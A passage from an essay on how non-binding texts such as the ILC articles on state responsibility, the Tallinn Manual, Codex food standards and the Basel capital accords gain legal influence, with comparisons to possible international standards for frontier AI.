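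States can refuse to join a treaty or join with reservations, and if few joined, the rest would seem to doubt its rules. A Commission text doesn't need ratification, so no list of parties shows which states stayed out, and a tribunal can cite the text in a case against any state. The opponents of a treaty in 2025 relied on much the same reasoning.

But a treaty can also influence states that do not join it. In the Danube case the Court also considered the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which grew out of an earlier Commission draft. The Convention did not apply to the 1977 treaty because the two countries had concluded that treaty before the Convention was in force between them. The Court nevertheless held that the Convention's provisions on ending and suspending treaties largely codified existing custom. So the Commission's work can become authoritative with or without a treaty.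 Caron's argument is strongest where negotiations would probably fail or leave the text much weaker. That outcome is plausible for state responsibility but hard to prove.

The United Nations' *Materials on the responsibility of states for internationally wrongful acts* (2023) records 453 instances in which international courts, tribunals and other bodies referred to the articles. The Secretary-General issued a further compilation in April 2025, *Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts* (2025). A passing mention counts as a reference, but it is much weaker evidence of influence than a decision that depended on an article. Some delegates observed in 2025 that tribunals cited certain provisions much less often than others, or not at all.

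Caron worried that the Commission's articles would have too much influence. As Bodansky and Crook summarise his warning, the articles are clear, seem concrete and look like a treaty, and on some issues there are few other sources. A tribunal may therefore apply them word for word, when it should treat them only as evidence of the rule. He was especially concerned about arbitrators, and wanted them to examine each article's history and context and ask whether the Commission had got the answer right.

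This danger would be at least as great for AI standards. A regulator with no tests of its own will find a tidy numbered list convenient, regardless of who wrote it or how little evidence supports it.

### Why lawyers take the texts for custom

The treatment of the articles is part of a wider pattern. In *Reflections of Customary International Law*, Bordin (2014) observes that courts, governments and international organizations increasingly cite the Commission's completed drafts, and treaties that codify law, as reflections of customary law. He calls these texts "non-legislative codifications" and looks beyond the two traditional explanations of their authority, which are that the treaties are evidence of state practice and that the drafts are the teachings of legal writers.

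The second explanation leaves out a good deal in the case of the articles. Governments had elected the Commission's members, asked for the text and commented on it as it developed. If the members had been only a group of learned authors, their draft on necessity should have carried about as much weight as an equally good treatise. The jurist Theodor Meron, whom Caron quotes, thought that the governments' involvement made the Commission's work more than teachings. He saw it as a stage in the UN's own law-making, which might also show what states and international organizations do in practice. The UK AI Security Institute may know far more about its subject than the Commission knew about dams, but it has no comparable mandate from other governments.

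Close ties to governments also make the Commission less independent. A content analysis by Jeffrey Morton, which Caron also cites, found its debates to be "a microcosm of world politics". That probably helps explain why governments find its texts acceptable, but it weakens the case for treating them as neutral reports of the law.

### New rules that pass as old ones

The most serious objection to the Commission's method is that it mixes codification with progressive development. The people who wrote its statute expected it to use somewhat different procedures for the two, but according to the German jurist Christian Tomuschat, again in Caron's notes, the Commission gave up separating them after a few years. The finished articles all have the same form, so a reader cannot tell from the wording alone which ones codify existing law. A state may then face a rule it never accepted, on the ground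 that the rule was already custom.

The distinction between codifying existing law and developing new law is sometimes fairly clear. Bodansky and Crook regard the articles on attribution as mostly traditional. They think the distinction matters more for countermeasures, the otherwise unlawful steps a state may take to make another state stop a breach. David Bederman, a contributor to the symposium they introduce, examines how far the articles on countermeasures depart from existing law.

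The distinction may become harder to draw over time. *Law-making in complex processes*, a study of the World Court and state responsibility, discusses Crawford's remark that the Commission's articles "encode" the way lawyers think about responsibility. It argues that the Commission also changed that thinking in encoding it, and that lawyers have absorbed its approach so thoroughly that they now struggle to identify the choices it made.

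The Commission's defenders can reply that it consults governments before finalising its texts. Governments can comment between the two readings and speak every year in the Assembly's legal committee. In 2000 the Commission also sent them the drafting committee's text for another round of comments, a step described as "unprecedented" in the United Nations record. Crawford collected the responses in his last report, which the Commission used to finalise the articles.

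These comments influenced the Commission's text. Bodansky and Crook attribute the removal of state crimes from the draft to the need for a text that states would accept. One Commission member thought that governments had too much influence. In the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 2683rd meeting* (2001), he complained that on one point the Commission was engaged in "regressive or recessive development" under threat from a handful of states.

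But only a minority of states submitted written comments. According to a study group of the International Law Association, quoted by Caron, sixteen did so in 1998 and twenty-one in 1999, when the UN had more than 180 members. Some groups of states commented more than others, and most comments dealt with basic issues rather than details of the articles. A government that stayed silent may have agreed with the draft, or it may not have had a lawyer free to read it. The reply is therefore strong against a state that took part and raised no objection, but much weaker against the many that never commented.

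The International Law Commission has taken up compensation as a new topic. According to the Commission's guide, the special rapporteur's work includes examining the "legal status" of Article 36, the provision on compensation that the Commission adopted in 2001.

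## The Tallinn Manual on cyber operations

The Tallinn Manual, the best-known attempt to state international law for a new technology, had no mandate from the UN or any other body of states. In April 2007, Estonia moved a Soviet war memorial out of the centre of Tallinn. For weeks afterwards, attackers flooded the websites of Estonian ministries, banks and newspapers with traffic. Lawyers could not say with confidence whether this broke international law, or what Estonia could lawfully do in return.

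A year later the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) opened in Tallinn. NATO accredits this research and training centre, and the centre's member governments pay for it. In 2009 it brought together a group of experts under Michael Schmitt, an American professor of military law, to work out how existing international law applied to cyber operations. Schmitt recalls in the Lieber Institute's *The Status and Influence of Expert Manuals* that there was almost no serious scholarship on the question then, and that governments had hardly considered it. He thinks the manual may have succeeded mainly because it appeared when there was so little other work on the subject.

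### How the experts reached agreement

The first edition came out in 2013 with 95 rules, mostly on war. About twenty lawyers and technical specialists wrote it, nearly all from Western countries. The Red Cross, US Cyber Command and a NATO command sent observers. The second edition, Tallinn Manual 2.0, followed in 2017 and has 154 rules. It also covers peacetime law, which applies to most cyber operations because few come close to war. The Atlantic Council's *International Law and Cyber Operations*, an account of its launch, counts nineteen authors, this time including experts from China and Thailand.

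Each edition prints short rules in bold type, meant to state the law as it is, with commentary under each. According to CESCUBE's *Revisiting Tallinn Manual 2.0 and Cyber Governance*, the rules needed unanimity, so the experts worded them broadly and recorded majority and minority views in the commentary. For example, the laws of war forbid attacks on civilian "objects", and most of the experts thought data was not an object, so deleting a city's civil records might not count as an attack on one. A minority thought at least some essential civilian data deserved this protection.

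Schmitt thinks this format helped the manual because governments "seldom felt boxed in" and could usually find support for their position somewhere in the commentary. But it also makes citations of the manual weaker evidence that states accept its rules, because two governments can cite the same page for opposite conclusions.

Governments did influence the second edition. The Dutch foreign ministry hosted several meetings, known as the Hague Process, where the project's leaders discussed drafts with representatives of more than fifty states and international organizations. Lawfare's *Tallinn 2.0* reports that legal advisers from over 35 states came to one of these meetings. Schmitt says the leaders often changed the text in response. No government had to endorse the result, and the CCDCOE's *Tallinn Manual* says the book gives only its authors' views, not those of NATO, the centre or any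 state. Lijnzaad (2022), in *Going for a test drive*, finds this typical of expert manuals on the laws of war. Self-appointed groups write them mostly without state involvement and call them non-binding, yet states take a particular interest in them and their rules may gain legal influence.

The strongest criticism of the drafting is that the experts drew on the law and practice of too few states. Tanodomdej (2019), in *The Tallinn Manuals and the Making of the International Law*, doubts that the manuals reflected existing law, because a few Western states dominated the process and the experts neglected the practice of states that cyber operations had affected. The first group of experts regularly consulted the military manuals of the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany. The Hague Process and a wider membership partly addressed this criticism for the second edition, but governments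 that comment on a draft have much less control over its wording than the people who write it.

### A rule against violating sovereignty

The most disputed rule in the second edition is Rule 4, which prohibits a state from conducting cyber operations that violate another state's sovereignty. The rule is nearly circular because it leaves open what counts as a violation. According to the commentary, an operation can violate sovereignty by intruding on a state's territory or by interfering with functions that only governments perform, such as running elections or collecting taxes.

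The experts graded intrusions on a state's territory by their effects. They generally agreed that causing physical damage from abroad violates sovereignty, for example by making a turbine tear itself apart. They also agreed that disabling equipment could be enough, but not on how badly it had to fail. They could not agree on whether operations with milder effects, such as planting dormant code or slowing a network, violate sovereignty.

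The United Kingdom rejected the rule. In May 2018 its Attorney General, Jeremy Wright, called sovereignty fundamental to the international order but said he was not persuaded that a specific prohibition on cyber activity followed from it. In the British view, a hostile operation in peacetime can still break the older rule against intervention, which forbids a state from coercing another on matters the other is entitled to decide. Manipulating the vote count in an election would probably break that rule, but secretly planting code in a ministry's network probably would not, because it does not force the ministry to do anything.

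Britain argues that sovereignty is a general principle, and that states have to turn it into particular prohibitions through treaties or custom. They have done this for airspace but, in Britain's view, not for computer networks. Paul Ney, the Pentagon's general counsel, made a similar argument in 2020, when he said that state practice was not widespread and consistent enough to show a general ban on cyber operations in another state's territory without its consent.

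Supporters of the rule reply that states have long objected to foreign agents who act on their soil without permission, even when the agents coerce nobody. If sending a technician abroad to disable a server violates sovereignty, it seems odd that disabling the same server remotely should be lawful. This is a good argument for applying the rule to operations that break things. It is less persuasive for operations that only gather information, because states have spied on one another for centuries without agreeing that it is illegal. Britain's government may find the narrow reading attractive because a broad rule would restrict its powerful intelligence agencies, but that does not make the reading wrong.

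### Eleven cyber incidents

Efrony and Shany (2018), in *A Rule Book on the Shelf?*, examined whether states accepted the Tallinn rules in practice by studying the behaviour of the states involved in eleven cyber operations that followed the first edition. They found it unclear whether states were ready to accept the rules. States also differed in how much they wanted legal certainty in cyberspace, though Efrony and Shany thought a growing need to coordinate responses to attacks might make governments more favourable to the rules.

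In the cyber incidents studied, states treated international law as optional, pursued legal and non-legal responses in parallel, and enforced the law only to varying degrees. The American response to the 2014 hacking of Sony Pictures is one example. The United States blamed North Korea, President Obama called the attack "cyber-vandalism", and the government then imposed sanctions under American law. It said very little about which international rule it thought North Korea had broken.

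This kind of silence is hard to interpret. A government may say nothing because it thinks no rule exists, is unsure who attacked it, does not want to reveal how it found out, or wants to keep the option of doing the same thing itself. Under the International Law Commission's guidance on custom, a failure to react counts as acceptance only if states were in a position to react and the circumstances called for it. Many cyber incidents would not meet both conditions. The study is therefore better evidence that states were not using the manual openly than that they rejected its contents.

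*Lex Lata Comes with a Date*, Boer's reply to the study, opens by remarking that the Tallinn Manual's goal was to state the law as it stood in June 2012. If so, whether governments ignored a rule in 2016 or adopted it later does not settle whether it was accurate on that date. *On the Shelf, but Close at Hand*, a reply by Mačák, defends the role of non-state initiatives in developing the law. To show how unsettled the field was, he cites a report that US Cyber Command had targeted individual Russian hackers to deter them from interfering in the 2018 midterm elections.

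### States publish their positions

States have said much more since then. France and the Netherlands published detailed views on international law in cyberspace in 2019, and both accepted that a cyber operation could violate sovereignty. Finland, New Zealand, Germany, Japan and Canada followed over the next three years, and the African Union adopted a common position in 2024. Schmitt now calls rejection of the rule "an outlier among States". He directed the project and has an interest in its success, but published positions mostly support him on this point.

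Governments have largely accepted the wording that the experts agreed on for the manual's sovereignty rule, but they disagree about what it means, as the experts did. The African Union considers any unauthorized access by a state to computer systems on another state's territory unlawful, however small the effect. Germany excludes negligible physical effects and minor loss of function, while New Zealand thinks more state practice is needed to settle the rule's boundaries. If a foreign agency plants dormant code in a ministry's computers and damages nothing, this violates the rule under the African Union's position but probably not under Germany's. Britain does not accept that the rule exists.

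Seventeen NATO members have national positions of their own, according to an early 2026 survey reported by ComplexDiscovery. Another ten are covered only by the European Union's common understanding, and five (Albania, Iceland, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Turkey) have published nothing. Belgium issued its position in 2025 and Slovenia in 2026. Coverage is less even outside NATO, but the African Union has issued a collective statement for its 55 members, as the EU has for its 27. Talks at the UN moved into a permanent forum after a five-year working group on the security of information technology ended in July 2025.

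Lanzoni (2025), in *The role of expert groups in shaping international cyberlaw*, uses the Tallinn Manuals to study how experts claim the authority to state rules and, with more difficulty, gain it. He argues that conditions favour them when the existing law is new or unclear, negotiations between governments have stalled, and the problem is urgent. Scholars then feel obliged to propose rules, and states may look to their writings for solutions. Lanzoni thinks it depends on the case whether this replaces the consent of states with the judgment of technicians, as some fear. In cyber law, many governments eventually stated their own positions, which is evidence against this fear. Zammit Borda and colleagues draw on his study for an example of scholarly writing with a significant role outside the courts.

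Governments had help in working out these answers. After the second edition appeared, the Netherlands paid for week-long courses on it for officials around the world, which members of the expert group taught at first. The Tallinn centre also helped produce a handbook for governments that want to write a national position. The University of Exeter's *New crucial guidance to empower nations to develop legal positions* describes the handbook as a one-year project with the foreign ministries of Estonia and Japan. Schmitt insists that the teachers set out the options and did not promote the manual's conclusions. But an official who learned the subject from the expert group will probably organize a national position around the group's questions, and Chief Justice Fuller's complaint about writers who repeat one another would then apply to governments too.

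### The Red Cross and the battlefield

The International Committee of the Red Cross had declared unwritten law in a much more laborious way. In 1995 a conference of governments and Red Cross societies asked it to report on the customary rules of humanitarian law, which limits how wars are fought. Researchers in nearly fifty countries collected military manuals, statutes, court judgments and official statements. Others searched international sources and the organization's archives on past conflicts. Jean-Marie Henckaerts and Louise Doswald-Beck published the result in 2005 as *Customary International Humanitarian Law*. It states 161 rules in one volume and sets out the evidence in another of more than 4,000 pages.

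The Red Cross had two advantages over the Tallinn group. Governments had joined in requesting its work, and it had a large record of practice, which it printed so that readers could check the rules against it. The Tallinn experts had little cyber practice to collect, so they mostly took rules from older fields and asked how those rules would apply to a computer network. This is a normal way for lawyers to reason, but it shows what a rule ought to mean in a new setting if governments are consistent, and they may not be.

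The United States was still not satisfied with the Red Cross study. In November 2006 John Bellinger, the State Department's legal adviser, and William Haynes, the Pentagon's general counsel, sent the organization a long letter about the study's method. They objected that the study gave too much weight to written materials, such as military manuals and UN resolutions, and too little to what armed forces did in operations. They also thought it paid too little attention to the states with the most experience of war. They examined four of the 161 rules in detail, including one on damage to the natural environment and one on exploding bullets, and argued that the evidence did not support them as stated.

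The Americans had a point, because a country can easily put a restriction in a manual if its army never expects to fight. But the conduct of armies is a poor guide on its own. If a force bombs a hospital and then denies it, the bombing is operational practice, yet the denial suggests that the force knew of a rule against it. Henckaerts defended the study in 2007 on roughly these lines, arguing that what states say matters as well as what they do. The International Law Commission's later guidance similarly counts both physical and verbal acts as practice.

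The American objection applies even more strongly to cyber operations. Soldiers fight partly in public, but intelligence agencies hide their work, so nearly all the available evidence is statements. The Netherlands accepts the sovereignty rule, yet Dutch newspapers reported in 2018 that its intelligence service had spent months inside the network of a Russian hacking group, watching the hackers through a security camera. The operation may be consistent with the rule, because the Tallinn experts did not think spying was unlawful in itself, but the Dutch government's published position alone does not show where it draws the line. If AI developers or governments publish safety commitments but keep their tests secret, outsiders will have the same difficulty.

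### Declaring law or setting the agenda

Some of the Tallinn rules report existing law. States already accepted that armies may not attack civilians, and hardly anyone seriously argued that they could do it with a computer. But Schmitt concedes that the existence of the sovereignty rule "may have been debatable in the past", and that past includes 2017, when the manual presented the rule as existing law. So the experts were at least partly proposing a rule, which many states later agreed to.

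It is unclear how much of that agreement the manual caused. China published its own broad view of sovereignty in cyberspace in 2021, and had been promoting the idea for years without help from the NATO-accredited centre behind the manual. Several smaller countries had reason to want protection from foreign hackers and might well have reached the same rule without the manual.

The manual's influence on the questions states consider is easier to see. Schmitt says the first group of experts was the first to draw significant attention to whether data counts as an object. States have since taken up the question, and some have rejected the majority's view that it does not. Norway, for example, treats data as an object that its forces may attack only if it is a lawful target. This suggests that the manual mainly set the agenda for states rather than settling the law.

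The third edition reverses the original order, with the experts now responding to positions that states have taken. When the project began, Schmitt said in a statement published by the University of Reading that governments were taking stands on how international law governs cyber activities. In 2021 the CCDCOE invited experts worldwide to suggest how the rules should change in light of this practice. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Professor Philippa Webb and Harriet Moynihan contribute to Tallinn Manual* (2025) announced a contribution on the peaceful settlement of disputes, and Just Security's *Marko Milanovic*, a biographical note on one of the two general editors, describes the third edition as ongoing.

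### Is there a manual for AI?

Frontier AI has no established counterpart to the Tallinn Manual. The nearest texts deal with war. The Oslo Manual of 2020, another expert restatement of the laws of armed conflict, has a section on remote and autonomous weapons. A commission on military AI that the Dutch government launched in 2023 published its report in 2025, but the report mainly recommended what governments should do and did not try to restate the law rule by rule. AI in armed conflict has also become a major focus of the Tallinn centre's annual conference, according to the Lieber Institute's *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age* (2026).

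Experts on military AI could restate much existing law, because the rules on choosing targets and protecting civilians apply whatever software an army uses. A group writing about testing commercial models before release would have to start from general duties, such as a state's duty not to knowingly let its territory be used to harm other states, and decide what these imply for a laboratory in California. The Tallinn experts faced a similar gap on sovereignty, and a decade later states still disagree about which cyber operations violate it.

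Rival groups could also produce competing manuals. This happened with the law on military activities in space, where a single group of experts split. Schmitt was among those who left because they thought some of the others were not objective enough. Each side wrote its own manual, so a government that wants an expert text on the subject now has to choose between them.

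## Food standards that a trade treaty made matter: the Codex Alimentarius

Governments can also agree to give legal effect to standards that an outside body has not yet written, as they did for food in the 1990s. The Codex Alimentarius (Latin for "food code") is a collection of international standards on subjects ranging from pesticide residues to the naming of canned fish. Two UN agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Health Organization (WHO), run the commission that adopts them. The commission first met in 1963, and its members now include more than 180 countries and the European Union.

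Codex standards are voluntary. In October 1995 a British minister correctly told Parliament that the Commission's limits on drug residues were "not binding on codex member countries" (Hansard, 1995). But a trade treaty that took effect in January of that year had given those limits legal consequences.

### From the scientists to the vote

Limits on veterinary drugs in food start with the Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives, a group of independent scientists. It estimates how much of a drug people can safely consume and recommends a maximum residue limit, the highest concentration allowed in meat or milk. The draft limit then goes through a procedure of up to eight steps. A committee of government delegates prepares it, governments comment, and the full Commission considers it at Step 5. After more comments and committee work, the Commission can adopt it at Step 8.

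Scientists recommend the limits, and governments decide whether to adopt them. The delegates seek consensus first. If they can't reach it, a simple majority is enough, and abstentions do not count as votes, according to the US Department of Agriculture's *Report of the United States Delegate to the 46th Session* (2023).

### What Article 3 requires

The World Trade Organization (WTO) opened in January 1995. One of its founding treaties, the *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures*, covers national rules against risks from food, pests and diseases. WTO members wanted to stop one another from using health rules as an excuse to keep out foreign produce. An annex defines "international standards" for food safety as those of Codex. This incorporation by reference is unusually open-ended because it has no cut-off date, so governments accepted standards that nobody had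 yet drafted.

Under Article 3, paragraph 1, members must base their measures on international standards where these exist, unless the agreement provides otherwise. Under paragraph 2, if a measure conforms to the international standard rather than just being based on it, WTO judges must presume that it is lawful unless a challenger proves otherwise.

Paragraph 3 lets a country choose more protection than the standard offers if it has a scientific justification or has followed the treaty's rules for deciding how much protection it wants. Those rules, in Article 5, require governments to base their measures on a risk assessment.

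The last two paragraphs require members to play a full part in Codex and its counterparts for animal and plant health, as far as their resources allow, and a WTO committee to monitor how far national rules are converging. A government that skips the Codex meetings may later have to defend its laws against a standard it did not help write.

### The beef hormones dispute

Farmers in the United States and Canada give their cattle hormones to make them grow faster. The European Community, whose consumers worried about cancer, banned this in 1988 and also kept out meat from treated animals.

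In July 1995, six months after the treaty took effect, Codex delegates in Rome considered standards for five of these hormones. European governments wanted to wait for a scientific conference later that year. The report of the Codex Alimentarius Commission shows that they lost the vote on postponement by 28 to 31, with five abstentions. The United States then asked for a secret ballot, and the standards passed by 33 votes to 29, with seven abstentions. The European Community's observer complained that the secrecy contradicted the Commission's promise of more transparency, and warned that the Community might rethink its participation. Several of its own member states dissociated themselves from the warning. (The Community joined Codex as a full member in 2003.)

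The United States and Canada challenged the ban at the WTO, and in 1997 they won before a panel, the first level of its dispute system. The panel decided that a measure was "based on" a standard only if it gave the same level of protection. Europe's ban was stricter than the Codex standards, so the panel found that it was not based on them and expected Europe to justify the difference.

In January 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body rejected this reading, for three reasons. In ordinary English, a measure that adopts only some elements of a standard can be based on it without conforming to it. The treaty's drafters had used the two phrases in different places, presumably on purpose. They had also described the convergence of national rules as a future goal, while the panel's reading would have turned Codex recommendations into "binding norms" immediately. The judges would not assume that sovereign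 states had accepted such a heavy obligation without much clearer language.

This reasoning kept Codex standards voluntary. If "based on" had meant "conform to", every WTO member would have had to match each Codex limit or justify a stricter one. The 33 delegations that won the secret ballot in Rome would in effect have legislated for more than a hundred countries. Under the Appellate Body's reading, a government can copy the standard and get the presumption, use parts of it without the presumption, or set its own higher level of protection. The judges called this last option an "autonomous right", not an exception to a general duty. The burden of proving a breach starts with the complaining country.

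Europe still lost, because Article 5.1 required its studies to reasonably support the ban, and they did not. The judges held that a government need not show that a risk exceeds some minimum size, and they did not accept that the ban was meant to protect Europe's beef farmers. But they required Europe to have assessed the particular risk it was acting on.

The duty to assess risks applies whether or not Codex has a standard. The ban also covered a sixth hormone, for which Codex had no standard, and Europe lost on that one too. The vote in Rome therefore mattered less than either side had expected. It would have mattered more to a country that allowed the hormones within the Codex limits and had to defend that choice.

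The ruling did not open the European market to hormone-treated beef either. In July 1999 the United States imposed 100 per cent duties on European goods worth $116.8 million a year, according to the US Trade Representative's *Measures concerning meat and meat products (hormones)*. Canada's measures were smaller, at about C$11.3 million, according to the European Commission's *WT/DS48*. Europe amended the ban in 2003 and claimed that it now complied. In 2009 it settled with Washington by giving more duty-free access to beef produced without certain growth hormones. A rich trading power that cares enough about a rule can apparently keep it by accepting retaliatory duties or making trade concessions, and the EU might well do the same over AI.

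### Sixty-nine votes to sixty-seven

Once a standard can help to win or lose a trade case, governments have more reason to fight over what it contains. One example is the dispute over ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs and cattle grow leaner. Food Safety News' *Codex Votes 69-67 to Advance Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork* reported that meat exporters had pushed for years for a Codex limit, which they expected would help them challenge importers, such as China and the EU, that tolerated no residues.

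The Commission had held the draft limits at Step 8 since 2010, and mediation among eleven of its members had failed. In July 2012 Ghana asked for a vote. This time the EU requested the secret ballot. According to USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012), delegates agreed to secrecy by 92 to 41, agreed to vote on adoption by 68 to 64, and adopted the limits by 69 to 67. FAO (2012) adds that there were seven abstentions. If one supporter had switched sides, the vote would have tied at 68 and the limits would have failed.

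The American delegation attributed the opposition mainly to consumer concerns, and considered the science settled apart from residues in lung tissue. The European Commission's *Statement by the EU on ractopamine* (2012) disputed this, because the EU's food-safety agency had found the data insufficient to propose any limit, so Europe could not rule out a risk to health. The vote decided which limits Codex would publish but could not settle a disagreement between two groups of scientists. The Council of the EU (2012) regretted that such a slim majority had adopted an international standard. Even the United States, which had won, thought votes should be a rare exception.

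Burkard (2017), in *The Ractopamine Dispute in the Codex Alimentarius Commission*, argues that the link to the WTO changed how Codex works. Early on, Codex resembled a club of senior food-safety officials who decided by consensus. Since 1995, he finds, potential trade disputes have overshadowed its proceedings, and delegates have increasingly decided by majority vote.

Countries can also fight over whether experts should assess a drug at all. In 2012 the EU and others opposed asking the expert committee to assess zilpaterol, another growth drug, arguing that the EU would block consensus on any limit anyway. The FAO's legal counsel advised that a drug that met the usual criteria should go on the list for assessment, and zilpaterol was added. The Commission adopted the limits in 2023 by 88 votes to 49. A similar dispute over AI might begin with which dangerous capabilities the experts may study.

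A stalemate can last even longer. At the 1995 meeting that adopted the hormone standards, delegates voted 33 to 31 to postpone limits for bovine somatotropin, a hormone that makes cows give more milk. DairyReporter's *Consensus not reached by Codex on rBST standard* (2015) reported that the draft was still at Step 8 twenty years later, after two more scientific reviews.

These cases are unusual for the Commission. In 2023 delegates adopted more than 400 pesticide limits and more than 400 provisions on food additives without a vote, and zilpaterol was the only text on which they failed to reach consensus. The trade link seems to have broken consensus at Codex mainly on a few growth drugs, where large exporters face large markets in which the product is unwanted. Many standards for frontier AI could divide governments in the same way, because a few countries develop the models and many others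 only buy access to them.

Governments also became wary of text that nobody had intended to be strict. In 1995 France reserved its position on standards for cereals and pulses because their optional provisions might serve as a reference at the WTO. On another occasion, the United States objected when the Codex Alimentarius Commission adopted a set of guidelines by 46 votes to 16. According to the Commission, the United States complained that members had not had time to consider the guidelines' legal effect under the WTO agreements.

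### The rule for other products

The WTO has a parallel treaty, the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, for product rules that are not about food safety or pests, such as rules on can labels and the design of electrical plugs. Article 2.4 requires members to use relevant international standards "as a basis for" their technical regulations, unless those standards would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to pursue a legitimate aim. Under Article 2.5, judges presume that a regulation is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade if it serves one of the aims the treaty lists, such as safety, and accords with the international standard.

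A dispute about sardines showed that this duty can be enforced. A Codex standard allowed sellers to call several species of fish "sardines" if they added a qualifier such as the country of origin. A European regulation reserved the name for a species found mainly in European waters, which kept it off cans of Peruvian fish. Peru complained, and in 2002 the Appellate Body ruled in its favour, because a regulation that contradicts a standard cannot be based on it. Europe then changed its rule. A government can thus depart from parts of an international standard fairly safely, but it will have trouble if its regulation flatly contradicts the standard.

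Europe had also argued that Article 2.4 covered only standards adopted by consensus. The Appellate Body disagreed, so a standard passed by a slim majority can still count.

Unlike the food-safety agreement, the technical barriers treaty does not list the bodies whose standards qualify. In 2000 the WTO committee that oversees it adopted six principles for developing international standards. A body should publish its drafts, let interested parties from all WTO members take part, seek consensus without favouring any one supplier or country, respond effectively to regulatory needs, avoid duplicating other bodies' work, and help poorer countries to participate.

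The principles gained legal weight in 2012, in a dispute over American "dolphin-safe" tuna labels. Mexico argued that the United States should have used a standard from a regional dolphin-protection agreement. The Appellate Body used the committee's principles to interpret the treaty and held that a standardising body must be open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members. New countries could join the dolphin agreement only if the existing parties invited them, so its standard did not qualify.

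A consortium of AI companies that chose its own members would fail the same test, regardless of its technical expertise. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) would almost certainly pass, since any country's national standards body can apply to join. It is less clear whether groups with individual or corporate members, such as the engineering society IEEE, would pass. American officials have long held that any body that follows the six principles can qualify, while EU law reserves the term "international standard" for the work of ISO, the IEC and the International Telecommunication Union.

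### Could these rules reach AI?

Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, cite a dataset of more than 1,400 AI-related standards and describe companies as unsure which to follow. If the technical barriers treaty applied to AI, it would give regulators a reason to prefer ISO and IEC texts over most others. A country that used those texts could expect its rules to be presumed not to create unnecessary obstacles to trade, while one that ignored them might have to defend its rules in a trade dispute.

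But the treaty covers only goods. A hospital scanner or a household robot is a good even if AI controls it, so the treaty applies to rules on its safety. Most people use a frontier model through a website or an app while the model runs on the developer's computers, which looks much more like a service. A model that customers download and run themselves is harder to classify, because WTO members have argued since the 1990s about whether software delivered online is a good, a service or something else.

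Services fall under a different treaty, the General Agreement on Trade in Services, which gives international standards much less weight. When judges decide whether a country's technical requirements comply with certain obligations, they must take account of the international standards that the country applies, but members have no duty to base their rules on those standards. The obligations also cover only the sectors that a country has agreed to open. The same safety test could therefore have a stronger position in trade law when a regulator applies it to a robot than when it applies it to a chatbot running on the same model.

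Governments sometimes treat AI rules as if the goods treaty might apply. The EU notified the technical barriers committee of its draft AI Act in 2021, although a government may do this out of caution, without conceding that it has to.

The content of the standards creates a second problem. The best-known AI standard from ISO and the IEC, ISO/IEC 42001, sets out how an organization should manage its AI work. The treaty covers the characteristics of products and how they are made, so a government could argue that a management standard is not relevant to a rule on what a model must be able to withstand. It could also call an ISO standard ineffective if the technology had moved on, which is likely because ISO takes about three years to write one. The treaty also lists national security among the legitimate aims, and governments will probably invoke it often for frontier AI.

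Enforcement has also weakened. In December 2019 the Appellate Body fell below the three judges it needs to hear an appeal, because the United States had blocked new appointments. A government that lost before a panel could then prevent a final ruling by appealing to a body that could not hear the case, unless it had joined the substitute arrangement that the EU, China and others set up in 2020.

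## Networks of regulators and expert panels: the Basel Committee and its AI counterparts

Codex standards needed a trade treaty before they carried much legal weight. International rules on how much capital a bank must hold spread worldwide without one, mainly because the officials who write them also regulate banks at home.

Central bank governors from a group of rich countries founded the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in 1974, after the collapse of Herstatt, a German bank, caused losses at banks abroad. According to its *Institutions represented on the BCBS*, the committee now has 45 members from 28 jurisdictions, all central banks or bank supervisors.

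According to the Basel Committee's *Charter*, the Committee's decisions "do not have legal force". Members instead commit to writing its standards into their own rules by an agreed date and to undergoing reviews of the result. They decide by consensus, and each should send someone senior enough to commit the institution. The Committee must consult the public on every new standard, normally for 90 days. Its standards are minimums, so any country may set stricter ones.

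The Basel Committee has no founding treaty and no legal personality, yet countries outside it also widely apply its standards, as *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance* points out. A Basel standard is only a proposal when the Committee publishes it, but the officials who agreed to it can start turning it into law in their own countries.

### The 8 per cent rule

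Banks lend mostly other people's money. A bank's capital is roughly the part of its funding that belongs to its shareholders, and it absorbs losses before depositors suffer any. More capital makes a bank safer, but a country that requires more may put its own banks at a disadvantage against foreign rivals. American bankers complained about this in the 1980s, especially about Japanese competitors. In January 1987 the United States and Britain agreed on a common approach to capital requirements. Other countries whose banks did business in New York and London then had a good reason to join.

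The Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988) set out the resulting agreement, usually called the Basel Accord. By the end of 1992, international banks were to hold capital worth at least 8 per cent of their assets, weighted by risk. At least half of that had to be core capital, meaning shareholders' equity and published reserves.

Suppose a Dutch bank has assets of $100 million:

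| Asset | Amount | Risk weight | Weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch government bonds | $20 million | 0% | $0 |
| Five-year loan to a French bank | $10 million | 20% | $2 million |
| Home mortgages | $40 million | 50% | $20 million |
| Loans to companies | $30 million | 100% | $30 million |
| Total | $100 million | | $52 million |

The bank needs at least $4.16 million of capital, which is 8 per cent of $52 million, and at least $2.08 million of this must be core capital. If it had made the five-year loan to a bank in Brazil, the loan's weight would have been 100 per cent, because Brazil was outside the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. The weighted total would then have been $60 million and the required capital $4.8 million.

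The Committee admitted that the weights involved "broad-brush judgements", and it justified the figure of 8 per cent only in general terms, citing consultations and preliminary testing. But even a rough number was useful, because supervisors could calculate it from a bank's accounts and use it to compare a bank in Tokyo with one in Toronto.

To reach consensus, the Basel Committee let each country decide which supplementary kinds of capital to count. One member thought only core capital should count, and a footnote records that it would keep pressing the point. After the public consultation, however, the Committee rejected a range of comments because accepting them would have weakened the emphasis on high-quality capital or upset the competitive balance between banks.

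### A club that wrote rules for others

Only twelve countries were represented on the Committee in 1988, but it sent the Accord to supervisors worldwide to encourage other countries to adopt it, and many did. Officials from countries outside the Committee had no say in the final text. Their governments could refuse to adopt it, but their banks might then find it harder to open branches abroad or borrow from foreign investors.

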